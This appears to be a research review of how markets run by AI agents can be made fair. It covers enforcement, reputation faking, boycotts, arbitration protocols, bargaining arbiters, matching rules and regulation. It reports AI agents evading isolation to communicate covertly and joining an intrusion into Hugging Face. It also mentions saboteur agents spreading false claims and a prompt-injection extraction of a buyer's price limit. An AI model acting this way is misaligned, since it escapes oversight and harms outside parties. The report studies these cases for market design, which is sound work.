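|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both agents delegate a trade to neutral software, neither can cheat | 1,556 |
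| Network rewiring | Agents cut their links to cheats and look for better partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | An outside regulator warns, fines and suspends them | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn each other | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 points | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone can see each agent's trust score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim can pay 1 point to bring a case | 852 |
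| Private sanctions | An agent can spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

Mediation did well in *CoopEval* too, but contracts did much worse here than they did there. Agents made only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. Contracts took several steps to agree, and agents broke 21.3% of those that came due, despite the penalty.

The complaints system shows how fees and fines can discourage victims from filing. Each complaint carried a fee of 1 point. A victim that won received 3 points, for a net gain of 2. If the adjudicator rejected the complaint, the victim lost the fee and was fined 2 points, for a net loss of 3. Filing was therefore worthwhile only if the victim had more than a 60% chance of winning.

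Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They then tried to undermine mediation with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. The first version, given basic instructions to cause harm, raised the honest agents' total by 14%, slightly more than the gap between mediation and network rewiring. The most damaging version cut that total by 13.3%. It mentioned real trades, added false claims about the partners' motives and made tempting offers that it did not honour. Even then, honest agents gained from trading in every round.

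The honest agents were all equally capable, so the experiment cannot show whether enforcement mainly helps strong agents or weak ones. Totals were less equal under mediation than under governance, with Gini coefficients of 0.221 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference could come from luck or an agent's place in the network, but not from differences in capability. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o often failed to use a helpful mediator, so weak agents might benefit less from mediation in a market with mixed models.

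### Private judges at medieval fairs

Medieval merchants travelled long distances to fairs, and a merchant who cheated there could go home before anyone found out. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a simple game to explain why merchants might have been honest anyway. Two honest traders gain 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains *α*, which is more than 1, and the partner loses *β*. Traders change partners every time, but everybody knows who cheated, and the cheater's next partner punishes them by cheating them.

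Cheating therefore brings an extra *α* − 1 now but costs 1 + *β* at the next trade. If *δ* is how much a gain at the next trade is worth today, cheating does not pay when

*δ*(1 + *β*) ≥ *α* − 1

For example, if a cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1, *δ* must be at least 0.5. A second condition, which ensures that cheats accept their punishment, gives the same threshold here. A merchant who rarely trades has a low *δ*, so he has less reason to protect his reputation.

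Merchants in a large community could not keep track of everyone's conduct, so private judges kept records under the law merchant, a commercial code that merchants developed themselves. In a model of this system, a trader pays the judge to find out whether a possible partner has ignored an earlier judgment. Only traders who ask can later bring a case. The judge can award damages but cannot force anyone to pay. If the loser refuses, the judge records the refusal, and traders who ask about him in future will avoid him.

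Every trader in the model has the same payoffs, so the model does not show whether the system would restrain an unusually powerful one. Milgrom and colleagues do consider a powerful judge, who might threaten to ruin honest traders' reputations unless they pay bribes, and show that the system can survive some threats of this kind. A platform that controls its sellers' ratings could make similar threats.

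Historians dispute the law merchant model's main example, the fairs of Champagne. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public authorities enforced contracts there. If so, the fairs are poor evidence that traders can manage without a state, though the model's logic could still hold elsewhere.

### Agents that can change their names

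Reputation restrains a cheat only if later partners recognise it. The 1990 model does not include false names, but they are easy to add. Suppose traders trust strangers, and the next partner recognises a cheat with probability *r*. Cheating then does not pay if

*rδ*(1 + *β*) ≥ *α* − 1

With the same payoffs as before and a *δ* of 0.9, *r* has to be at least 56%. An AI agent can change its name much more easily than a merchant could change his face.

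Copying an agent or replacing its model causes other problems. If a company makes a hundred copies of an agent with an excellent record, it is unclear whether they should all inherit that record. A company can also keep an agent's name but change the model behind it, so a careless model can benefit from a rating that a careful one earned. In a Moltbook post that Dube and colleagues reproduce, an agent describes switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to another company's model, Kimi K2.5, within seconds.

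Xiong, Li and colleagues (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a real reputation system for agents, on three blockchains. More than 170,000 agents had registered by May 2026. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. Owners cannot rate their own agents, but they can create other accounts to do so. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Without these reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base, one of the three blockchains, would have had no valid reviews. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

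Small traders can also afford fake reviews at these prices, but they probably lose more than large ones when ratings become worthless. Travellers already know the large hotel chains, while an unknown guesthouse needs believable ratings to show that it is honest. Without those ratings, cautious agents may book with a chain.

Permanent records would not fully solve this. Hadfield and Koh point out that such records could exclude an agent that once broke a contract by accident, and can steer trade towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. Attaching the record to the principal, for example through a register of agents, would make it harder for the principal to escape a bad reputation by changing software.

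### When a trader is too large to boycott

Good records do little to restrain a party that others have to trade with. Medieval merchants faced this problem with the rulers of trading centres, who could promise them safety and then seize their goods. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds solved it. In their model, a single merchant's boycott barely hurts the ruler, because once trade has grown to its most efficient level, the taxes from one more merchant are worth almost nothing, and less than the goods the ruler could take from him.

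A large platform is in a similar position. Suppose it wrongly keeps 3,000 dirhams that it owes a guesthouse. If the guesthouse leaves in protest, most of its guests will book another hotel on the same platform, so the platform may lose only 200 dirhams a year in fees. If 500 guesthouses leave together, it loses at least 100,000 dirhams a year, and probably more because travellers will have fewer hotels to choose from. The platform therefore has a reason to pay only if the guesthouses threaten to leave together.

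Boycotts of this kind sometimes worked. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif describes how the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish merchants a 10% tariff instead of the usual 5% around 1050. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and after a year the ruler removed the extra charge. The boycott worked partly because Tunisia was a rival trading centre.

Boycotts are hard to sustain. As merchants leave, each one who stays becomes more valuable to the ruler, who can then credibly promise good treatment to anyone who breaks the boycott. Greif and colleagues conclude that guilds had to punish members who broke a boycott. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue instead that guilds only had to restrict their membership. An association that anyone can join may therefore be too weak to sustain a boycott, but a closed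 one leaves some small traders without protection.

AI agents could learn of an abuse and stop trading within minutes, whereas medieval news travelled slowly. But the people or firms the agents act for would still have to give up the income. A guesthouse that gets most of its bookings from one platform may not last a month without it, while the platform can exclude a guesthouse at almost no cost.

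A platform may still want to limit its own power. Rulers cooperated with the guilds because merchants who felt safe brought more trade. In agent commerce, OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026, when only about 12 of Shopify's merchants had gone live, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Buy, Hire, and Pay Other Agents* (2026). OpenAI had not built the systems for sales tax and shoppers were reluctant to pay inside a chat, so this was not a boycott. But a new platform that needs sellers has more reason to accept limits on its power than one that sellers have already joined.

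### Terms attached to a payment

Courts and arbitrators can act against the principal, who has money and cannot escape a judgment by replacing the agent. But they need evidence of what the agents agreed. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many losses will fall on whichever party cannot prove its version of events. Google's payment mandates can show what information each party received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that the mandates do not help when an agent buys something its principal did not approve.

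In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to fill part of this gap. The protocol links a payment to the terms of the deal, the law that governs them and the procedure for disputes. The seller publishes a file that points to this information. Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms and computes their hash, a short code like those that identify protocol documents in Agora. The agent can pay if this hash matches the one the seller quoted. The payment record then includes the hash, and both sides keep a copy of the terms.

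Suppose the traveller booked a refundable room, and the hotel later produces terms that rule out refunds. The hash of the new terms will not match the one in the payment record, so she can prove that they are not the terms her agent accepted. This is especially useful against a large company, because she doesn't have to rely on the company's own records. But the proof works the same way when the accepted terms are unfair. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* also states that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable.

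The parties can name an arbitrator, a private judge whose rulings courts will generally enforce. According to the Legal Context Protocol's website, the association's rulings are enforceable in over 170 countries under an international treaty, the New York Convention. The winning party can use such a ruling to collect money from a hotel chain's bank account, even if the chain has put nothing in escrow and does not care about its ratings.

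### Who chooses the forum

The American Arbitration Association says that the parties choose the governing law and the forum, meaning the court or arbitrator that hears a dispute. In practice, the seller chooses first. Agent Legal Context's *The Solution*, an earlier draft of the protocol, has the seller publish the file. If a hotel's file names an arbitrator in New York, a traveller's agent can accept that arbitrator, try to negotiate or book elsewhere.

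*Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a system for agents to license data and creative work to each other, and it gives the seller a similar advantage. The seller's agent drafts the terms, including the governing law and how disputes are resolved. The buyer's agent may reply with changes, but in the simplified sample code the seller's agent can adjust only the royalty rate, so the buyer cannot change the forum for disputes.

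An expensive forum lets the stronger side break small promises. Suppose a travel agency has an 80% chance of winning back 600 dirhams from a hotel. The claim is worth 480 dirhams on average, so the agency should drop it if the case would cost more than that. If the case would cost 2,000 dirhams, the hotel could keep up to 2,500 without giving the agency a reason to sue. Under the fixed-agent test, the hotel's choice of forum is biased if a cheaper one would decide such cases equally well.

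Many payments between agents are far too small to dispute in any ordinary forum. Tech Times reports that payments through x402 averaged less than $0.31 by late April 2026. A seller that cheated a million buyers out of ten cents each would gain $100,000, and no buyer would have reason to complain alone. For markets with many small sales, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance suggests checking delivery before or around the time of payment. Buyers could also combine their claims, much as guild members boycotted together, but the seller might choose terms that forbid this.

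AI judges may make small claims affordable. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes a system from July 2026 in which several language models decide disputes over agents' contracts. The article compares the system with US civil cases, which take 344 days on average.

A cheap judge helps the weaker side only if it does not always rule for the better-written argument. Models differed greatly in how well they persuaded each other in *NomicLaw*, and fake awards misled some small models in Bansal and colleagues' marketplace. A company with a stronger agent might therefore win more cases on the same facts. Researchers could test this by giving the judges the same dispute many times and having a strong and a weak agent swap sides.

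## Market rules meant to protect weaker agents

An AI judge may favour the side with the better argument, just as haggling may favour the better negotiator. Several designs try to reduce the advantage that skill and money give, including fixed formulas for the price, bans on certain tools, equal budgets for bidders, and rules under which honesty is the best strategy. A company could adopt any of these designs, and so could agents that set their own protocol.

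### A price set by fixed code

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes an arbiter, a program with fixed rules that stands between a buyer's agent and a seller's. The agents may search and talk, but no price they mention is binding. The buyer's side gives the arbiter a secret maximum price, and the seller's software submits a secret minimum. Neither side's language model chooses these numbers. If the minimum is above the maximum, the arbiter reports no agreement. Otherwise it sets the price halfway between them, and the buyer has to approve it before any money moves.

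In Cognizant's example, a hotel package has a floor of $910 and the buyer has a ceiling of $1,000. The price is $955, so each side gains $45. This is Nash's bargaining solution with equal weights.

If both sides report their limits honestly, the arbiter would give each side 50% of the surplus, whichever models they use and however well they haggle. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a seller's share depended heavily on its model.

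The arbiter also protects a buyer who carelessly sets too high a ceiling, by capping it at the seller's catalogue price. The package in the example has a catalogue price of $1,050, so a buyer who entered $1,500 would pay $980 rather than the plain midpoint of $1,205. However, the seller chooses the catalogue price and could raise it to weaken this protection.

The arbiter equalises the agents, but their principals can still differ in bargaining power. A buyer who can get an equally good package elsewhere for $940 should enter $940 as her ceiling, and she would then pay $925. A buyer with an urgent trip and no alternative has a higher ceiling and pays more.

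### When a side misstates its limit

Cognizant acknowledges that the arbiter has no safeguard against false limits. Suppose a seller whose true floor is $910 guesses that the buyer's ceiling is $1,000 and reports a floor of $980. If the guess is right, the price becomes $990, and the seller gains $80 instead of $45. But if the ceiling is really $970, there is no deal, and the two sides lose a $60 surplus.

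Whether a seller gains by reporting a false floor depends on how much they know. Suppose buyers' ceilings are equally likely to be anywhere from $910 to $1,010, and buyers report them honestly. The table shows the average gain for a seller whose true floor is $910, counting a failed deal as zero.

| Floor the seller reports | Chance of a deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $910 (honest) | 100% | $25.00 | $25.00 |
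| $943 | 67% | $33.33 | $11.22 |
| $980 | 30% | $23.25 | $2.25 |

A seller that knows only this range does best by reporting about $943, even though a third of its deals then fail. Reporting $980 is profitable only if the seller can tell that the buyer's ceiling is close to $1,000. Reporting it to every buyer earns the seller less than honesty would. A seller that knew every buyer's ceiling could take almost all of the surplus.

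The arbiter therefore replaces haggling with guessing, and a large company can probably guess better. It may have records of what thousands of travellers searched for and paid, while a guesthouse has a few dozen bookings. If the buyer has told her agent her ceiling, the company could also try to get it out of the agent in conversation, as "Inject+Voss" did in the negotiation contest.

Each side can work out the other's limit from the price. A seller that reported $910 and got $955 can double the price and subtract its own figure to get the buyer's limit of $1,000. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later version, shown with a fictional hotel, that restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking. This stops a traveller's agent from trying one ceiling after another to find the hotel's floor, but a hotel chain can still learn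 one ceiling from each of thousands of travellers. Cognizant presents the arbiter as a minimum viable implementation. Its demonstration covers one successful booking and one failed one, so it doesn't show who gains over many deals.

### The cost of getting honest answers

Buyers can misstate their limits too. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a market in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed offer. In equilibrium, each side bases its offer on its own limit and its beliefs about the other's.

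In the standard textbook example, both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the price is halfway between the offers. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with ceiling *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 8⅓, and a seller with floor *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 25. A buyer with a ceiling of 60 offers about 48, and a seller with a floor of 40 asks for about 52. They make no deal, although any price between 40 and 60 would have suited both. In this equilibrium, buyers and sellers trade only if the surplus is at least 25, and they achieve about 84% of the possible gain.

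A better formula cannot remove the problem completely. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that, in general, no rule brings about every worthwhile deal when four conditions hold: each side's price limit is private, nobody can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile deal exists, either side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money.

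In Cognizant's example, a buyer has no reason to understate her ceiling if her report cannot change the price she pays. The arbiter could therefore charge her the seller's floor, $910, whenever a deal is worthwhile and, for the same reason, pay the seller the buyer's ceiling, $1,000. Both sides would then report honestly, but the arbiter would have to cover the $90 difference on every such deal. If it charged entry fees large enough to do so, some traders would do better to stay away.

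The theorem also applies to free haggling, so it is not a reason to prefer haggling to the arbiter. Bergemann and colleagues mention it as context for their finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains.

For decades, nobody knew how large the loss had to be in the worst case. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best possible rule always achieves at least half of the gain that would be available if both limits were known, up from an earlier guarantee of about 32%. It also found cases in which no rule can do better than half. But the best rule is often complicated, and it requires knowing exactly how likely each limit is. A platform with a lot of data might manage this, but two agents that have just met probably could not.

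A fixed price is much simpler. If a third party sets the price at $950, each side only has to say yes or no, and neither can gain by lying or by guessing the other's limit. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that fixed prices, including prices drawn at random, are the only rules that make honesty the best strategy whatever the other side does, without subsidising the trade or forcing anyone to take a loss.

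A fixed price prevents some good deals. A seller with a floor of $960 and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 would not trade at $950. In the textbook example, a fixed price of 50 achieves 75% of the possible gain, compared with about 84% when both sides make strategic offers. Giving up those nine percentage points to stop rewarding the better guesser could be reasonable in a market with many weak agents. But the choice of price then matters a great deal. In Cognizant's example, a price of $990 instead of $920 would move $70 from the buyer to the seller.

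### Banning a tool

Instead of fixing the price, a platform could limit which AI models or tools the agents may use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, who also proposed the coin toss between message formats, give an example in which two parties bargain over a contract. Each chooses an expensive AI model or a cheap one, and one party can also pay for a tool that looks up market prices. In the version below, a hotel negotiates with a travel agency, and only the agency can use the tool.

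Whatever the other side does, each party does best with the cheap model, and the agency does best with the tool. The table shows their payoffs after costs.

| | Hotel | Travel agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency may use the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Platform bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The total rises because the tool mostly helps the agency win a larger share of the surplus, about 53% instead of 45%. The tool increases the surplus by 0.24 but costs 0.91. Using it leaves the agency only 0.05 better off and the hotel 0.72 worse off.

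The ban is efficient, but it does not protect the agency, which is the weaker side. The tool let the agency match the hotel's payoff. Without it, the agency gets less than half of the surplus, and the hotel's payoff is 0.77 higher.

The result depends on who has the tool. If the agency started with 55% of the surplus instead of 45%, with nothing else changed, the ban would raise the hotel's payoff from 2.88 to 3.62 and lower the stronger agency's by only 0.07. Someone who wants to protect weak traders therefore needs to know who relies on a tool before banning it, and the increase in total welfare does not show this.

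A payment could make the ban acceptable to both sides. If the hotel paid the agency 0.39, each would end up with about 4.23, more than either got before the ban. The payment would not make the ban less efficient, so efficiency does not justify leaving the agency with a loss. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that designers could require an intervention to leave nobody worse off.

Such a ban works only where a platform controls what the agents can access. A large company could secretly run a price tool on its own computers, while a small agency that rents all its software through the platform would have to comply, so the ban would make small traders weaker.

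Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested restricting which models each side could use, based on results from bargaining games between 13 older models. When they limited both sides to Google's Gemini models and excluded one outdated version, the total payoff in equilibrium rose by about 11%. When they included that version, a second equilibrium appeared, with a lower total payoff than before the restriction. A small mistake in a platform's list of approved models could therefore do harm. Limiting both sides to one supplier's models would also give that supplier all the business, and the supplier might own the platform.

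### Equal budgets

A rich buyer can outbid a poor one even if their agents are equally good. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose markets in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency. The users' agents then use it to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair distribution of resources. The result should pass his "envy test", meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. People may still end up with very different things, but only because their preferences differ.

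In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two users' agents want the same holiday accommodation. One user cares more about the booking, so her agent pays the other agent in the special currency to give way. The other user can then spend that currency on something she cares about more. With ordinary money, the richer user might have won both times.

The budgets stay equal only if users cannot pool or sell them. Suppose each user receives 100 credits a month. A company that starts with 100 and buys 50 from each of 20 people then has 1,100. The sellers presumably preferred the cash, but everyone who bids against the company is worse off. Tomašev and colleagues accept that somebody would have to regulate the exchange between the special currency and ordinary money. A complete ban on transfers would not fit their holiday example, in which one agent can pay another to give up a room. Agents that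 can make such payments can also transfer credits for nothing in return and settle in cash elsewhere.

It is also unclear who should count as one user. Suppose a platform gives hotels equal credits to bid for the top places in its search results. If every hotel gets 100, a chain of 40 hotels has 4,000 and an independent guesthouse has 100. If every company gets 100, the chain has a reason to register each hotel as a separate company. Equal budgets therefore require a reliable way to tell who is behind each account, and Xiong and colleagues' work on fake reviewers suggests that agent markets do not yet have one.

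Even when users have equal budgets, a more skilled agent can win more. Suppose two users with 100 credits each bid for three equally useful time slots on a shared computer. The bids are sealed, and the winner of each slot pays what it bid. A simple agent spreads its credits evenly and bids 34, 33 and 33. A better agent expects this, bids 50, 50 and 0, and wins the first two slots. The simple agent wins the third for 33 credits, which leaves its user with one slot and 67 credits. If unspent credits expire, she would rather have the other user's two slots, so the auction fails the envy test.

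Letting credits carry over would compensate her, and reopening the bidding until nobody wanted to change a bid would give her agent a chance to respond. Neither change would help if her agent misjudged what she wanted. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid better and make better use of what they win. They also note that the scheme leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one in the market.

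The proposal suits things that a platform or a community already owns. A hotel has to pay its staff in ordinary money, so it would have little reason to accept credits for a room. A platform could use credits to decide which traveller gets the first chance to book, but the traveller would still need enough money to pay for the room.

### Whether proven rules work with language models

Economists have designed rules under which a participant can never gain by lying. These rules could help weak agents because cleverer agents can't gain by strategising. But the proofs show only that honesty is the best strategy, and an agent might not realise this.

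*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests rules for matching two groups, such as job seekers and companies, without using prices. It compares five such rules with two forms of free negotiation. Each market had five agents on either side, all running on the same model, either GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it easier to find lies that would benefit them. The researchers used five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran each combination 100 times.

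One of the rules, deferred acceptance, works like this:

1. Each job seeker submits a ranked list of companies, and software applies to the first company on every list.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. The software sends each rejected applicant to the next company on their list.
4. A company may drop the applicant it is holding if it receives a better one.
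5. The matches become final only when there are no more applications to send.

A job seeker loses nothing by listing a popular company first, because a rejection there does not reduce their chances at their second choice. Under another rule, the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is immediately final. A job seeker who honestly lists a popular company first may be rejected and find that their second choice has already filled its place, so they can sometimes do better by lying about their preferences.

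The agents behaved much as the theory predicts. Under the Boston mechanism they often submitted false rankings, which tended to get them better matches at other agents' expense. Under deferred acceptance they mostly submitted true rankings. The table compares the agents with people in earlier experiments. For the first two rules, it covers the two sets of preferences in which an agent could gain by lying under the adjusted version.

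| Rule | Is honesty always a job seeker's best strategy? | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which gives up some stability to improve job seekers' matches | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship, in which job seekers choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The comparison for random serial dictatorship is looser, because the experiments with people used different instructions.

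The rules also improved the results. A matching is stable if no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matchings in at least 86% of trials in every combination. When the agents negotiated freely with partners they met at random, the best combination reached only 60%. Free negotiation did better when job seekers could choose whom to approach, and a few combinations then produced stable matchings almost every time.

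Complexity made the agents less honest. Under a rule called top trading cycles, job seekers in effect exchange their priority at different companies. Lying never gets them a better match, but Gemini's agents were honest only about 70% to 90% of the time. The wording of the task also affected the results, even though the underlying problem was the same. Across all the rules and negotiations, about 60% of matchings were efficient for the applicants in the jobs setting, compared with about 67% in the school and nursery settings.

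Deferred acceptance can still favour one side. It chooses the stable matching that is best for the side that applies and worst for the side that receives applications. If companies applied to job seekers instead, the advantage would reverse. A rule can therefore ensure that job seekers gain nothing by misstating their preferences, yet still give companies worse matches than another stable rule would. Hoshino and colleagues also cite a proof that no stable rule makes honesty the best strategy for both sides.

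In their August 2026 study of negotiation over Agent2Agent, Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed-bid auction with three bidders who valued an item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. This auction can be efficient without a subsidy because the seller has no private limit to misstate.

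The researchers ran 30 auctions with each of two small models from Meta, and the right bidder won every time. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly honest in all 30, but Llama 3.1 8B's was honest in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

In the example, those errors would cost nothing. A bidder who values the item at 90 and faces a highest rival bid of 65 wins and pays 65 whether it bids 75 or 100. But if the highest rival bid were 85, a bidder who bid 75 would lose an item it could have bought for 5 less than its value. If the rival bid were 95, a bidder who bid 100 would win the item at a loss of 5. A weak agent's mistakes therefore hurt it only when the bidders' values are close. A platform that checked only whether the right bidder won would not detect the difference between the two models.

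Albayaydh and Zhao got poorer results from bargaining. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. Splitting everything evenly achieves 75% of the possible gain, while giving each agent all of its preferred good achieves 100%. With structured messages and software that checked them, the two models averaged 78% and 83%. The checks made results more consistent but did little to help the agents find better trades. In a third task, three agents agreed on how to divide five jobs in only one of 24 attempts, but a flaw in the set-up makes that result hard to interpret.

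Neither experiment put strong and weak models in the same market, so neither directly measured how much these rules protect weak agents from strong ones. Agents lied often and profitably under the Boston mechanism, which suggests that a strategic agent could gain a lot there and that deferred acceptance would remove most of that gain for job seekers.

A platform might get more honest reports by telling agents that honesty is their best strategy under its rule. Hoshino and colleagues left this advice out of their instructions, yet some agents recognised the rule and recalled the strategy from their training. The researchers suggest publishing explanations of such rules where future models will learn from them. Agents would also need a way to check that the platform uses the rule it describes, because a dishonest platform could give the same advice and then use the agents' honest reports against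 them.

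## Whether an outside authority should set the rules

A platform that tells agents to bid honestly could be lying about how its auction works, and the agents' principals would have trouble finding out. An outside authority that neither owns the platform nor trades on it could inspect the software, and few people would object if it did only this. Whether it should also choose the auction rule is more controversial.

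Google and OpenAI already write rules for other people's agents, but they also do business in the markets those rules cover. "Outside authority" here means a body without such a stake, usually a regulator, a legislature or a court.

### The case for outside design

Agents can agree on rules that hurt people outside the agreement. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were working through OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI intended each to work in isolation. Törnberg recounts that they found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed shared conventions that helped them work together. To learn more about the tests, about 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no say in the agents' conventions.

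Something similar could happen in a market. Suppose the agents of every hotel near an airport agree that nobody will offer a discount after 6 p.m. All the hotels consent, but stranded travellers pay more. The agents may not need to agree at all. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same problem at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms try too few alternatives, and forcing them to explore more pushes prices back down. A seller that profits from high prices has no reason to make its algorithm explore more, so an outside authority would probably have to require it.

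People also can't object to a loss they don't notice, and participants in Project Deal hardly noticed theirs. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, expects such problems to become harder to spot. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that closer personalisation could hide how an agent steers users, perhaps towards products that earn a company more but suit them less.

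The CMA also worries about lock-in. A traveller whose agent has learned her preferences over several years may be unable to move what it has learned to a competitor. A new platform with fairer rules would then struggle to attract her, even if she knew about the rules and preferred them.

Small traders can do little to punish a large platform unless they leave it together. Under British consumer protection law, by contrast, a company can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people it harmed, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*.

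### The case against

The best evidence that people can manage without imposed rules comes from Ostrom. *Governing the Commons* describes pastures and irrigation systems that had survived for centuries under rules their users made and enforced. The users knew local conditions, could see who took too much, and usually punished a first offence lightly.

Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) summarises work by Ostrom and others in which groups sharing a resource achieved 37% efficiency without communication, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. Ruan and Zhang add that people comply better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. This claim is less certain, because one of the studies they cite, by Abatayo and Lynham (2016), seems to have found no difference in how much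 people took.

These results are about looking after a shared resource. A village can manage its fishery well and still give most of the fish to a few families, so high efficiency does not show that the rules are unbiased. Ostrom also left some role for governments. Two of her eight principles for lasting institutions are that outside authorities recognise the users' right to organise and that large systems work in several layers.

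Krier's hope that agents will make bargaining cheap suggests a related argument, that businesses know their own circumstances better than a regulator does. A mountain guesthouse may need ten days to refill a cancelled room, while an airport hotel may need an hour. Their agents could write a different cancellation rule for each booking, but a regulator would probably write one rule for everybody.

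Traders' knowledge of their own market helps the weak side only if that side keeps enough of the surplus, as an invented example shows. Suppose two kinds of market are equally common and a different rule suits each. The right rule produces a surplus of 120 and the wrong one 100. A regulator that cannot tell the markets apart imposes a single rule, which produces 110 on average and splits it evenly, so the weak side gets 55. Traders would pick the right rule, but if the strong side uses its power over the rules to take 60% of the surplus, the weak side gets 48. The weak side does better under self-set rules only if it keeps more than about 46% of the surplus.

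The answer changes if the wrong rule produces only 60. The regulator's rule would then average 90 and give the weak side 45, so the weak side would prefer the self-set rule, even with only 40% of the surplus. Nobody has measured either figure for agent markets, so people who disagree about whether an outsider should design the rules may just be making different guesses about these figures.

Regulators also move slowly. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four British regulators, consulted firms that work with agents and concluded that these systems act and change far faster than current governance processes can review. A regulation could therefore outlast the models it was written for. If a regulator had made double auctions compulsory after testing them only with GPT-5.4 mini, it might have had to spend months undoing the mistake once traders moved to the larger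 GPT-5.4, which did much worse in Struski and colleagues' tests.

An outside authority could also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large companies can afford staff to answer every consultation, and a demanding licence may suit them if it keeps smaller competitors out. Private standards bodies can be captured too, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect bodies. A court can usually review a regulator's decision, which is an advantage over a private committee. But a trader can leave a private protocol more easily than it can leave a country.

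Even some regulators are wary of regulating too much. The CMA argues that sweeping regulation would hold back innovation and growth, and the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* presents regulation as something that should enable innovation. Both bodies still want consumers to be protected, so the issue for them is how much to prescribe.

### Registration, licensing and approved protocols

Hadfield and Koh start with identity, because courts and credit agencies need to know whom they are dealing with. They point out that legal identity is an institution that people had to build. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects partly to tax them. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies still have to register before they can sue or be sued, but AI agents have no equivalent.

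One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. A hotel chain could then no longer blame its software. But the law seldom holds people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, so this would require new liability rules. It could also burden small businesses more than large ones. A guesthouse might go bankrupt if its agent sold the same room to 30 travellers, while a chain could absorb the loss.

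The alternative is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation. The agent would own assets that a court could seize to pay damages. But a company could give an agent 1,000 dirhams and send it out to sign contracts worth 50,000. The company would collect the profits, and anyone the agent harmed could recover only 1,000. A minimum deposit would reduce this risk, although small traders would find it harder to pay.

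Licensing would control which agents may trade at all. Hadfield and Koh compare it to occupational licensing and suggest that agents might need special training before they work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. A simple arithmetic test could probably exclude models that accept loss-making contracts, as the oldest models in Liang and Xu's experiment often did. This would protect small firms from their own agents' mistakes, but some would have to pay for a better model.

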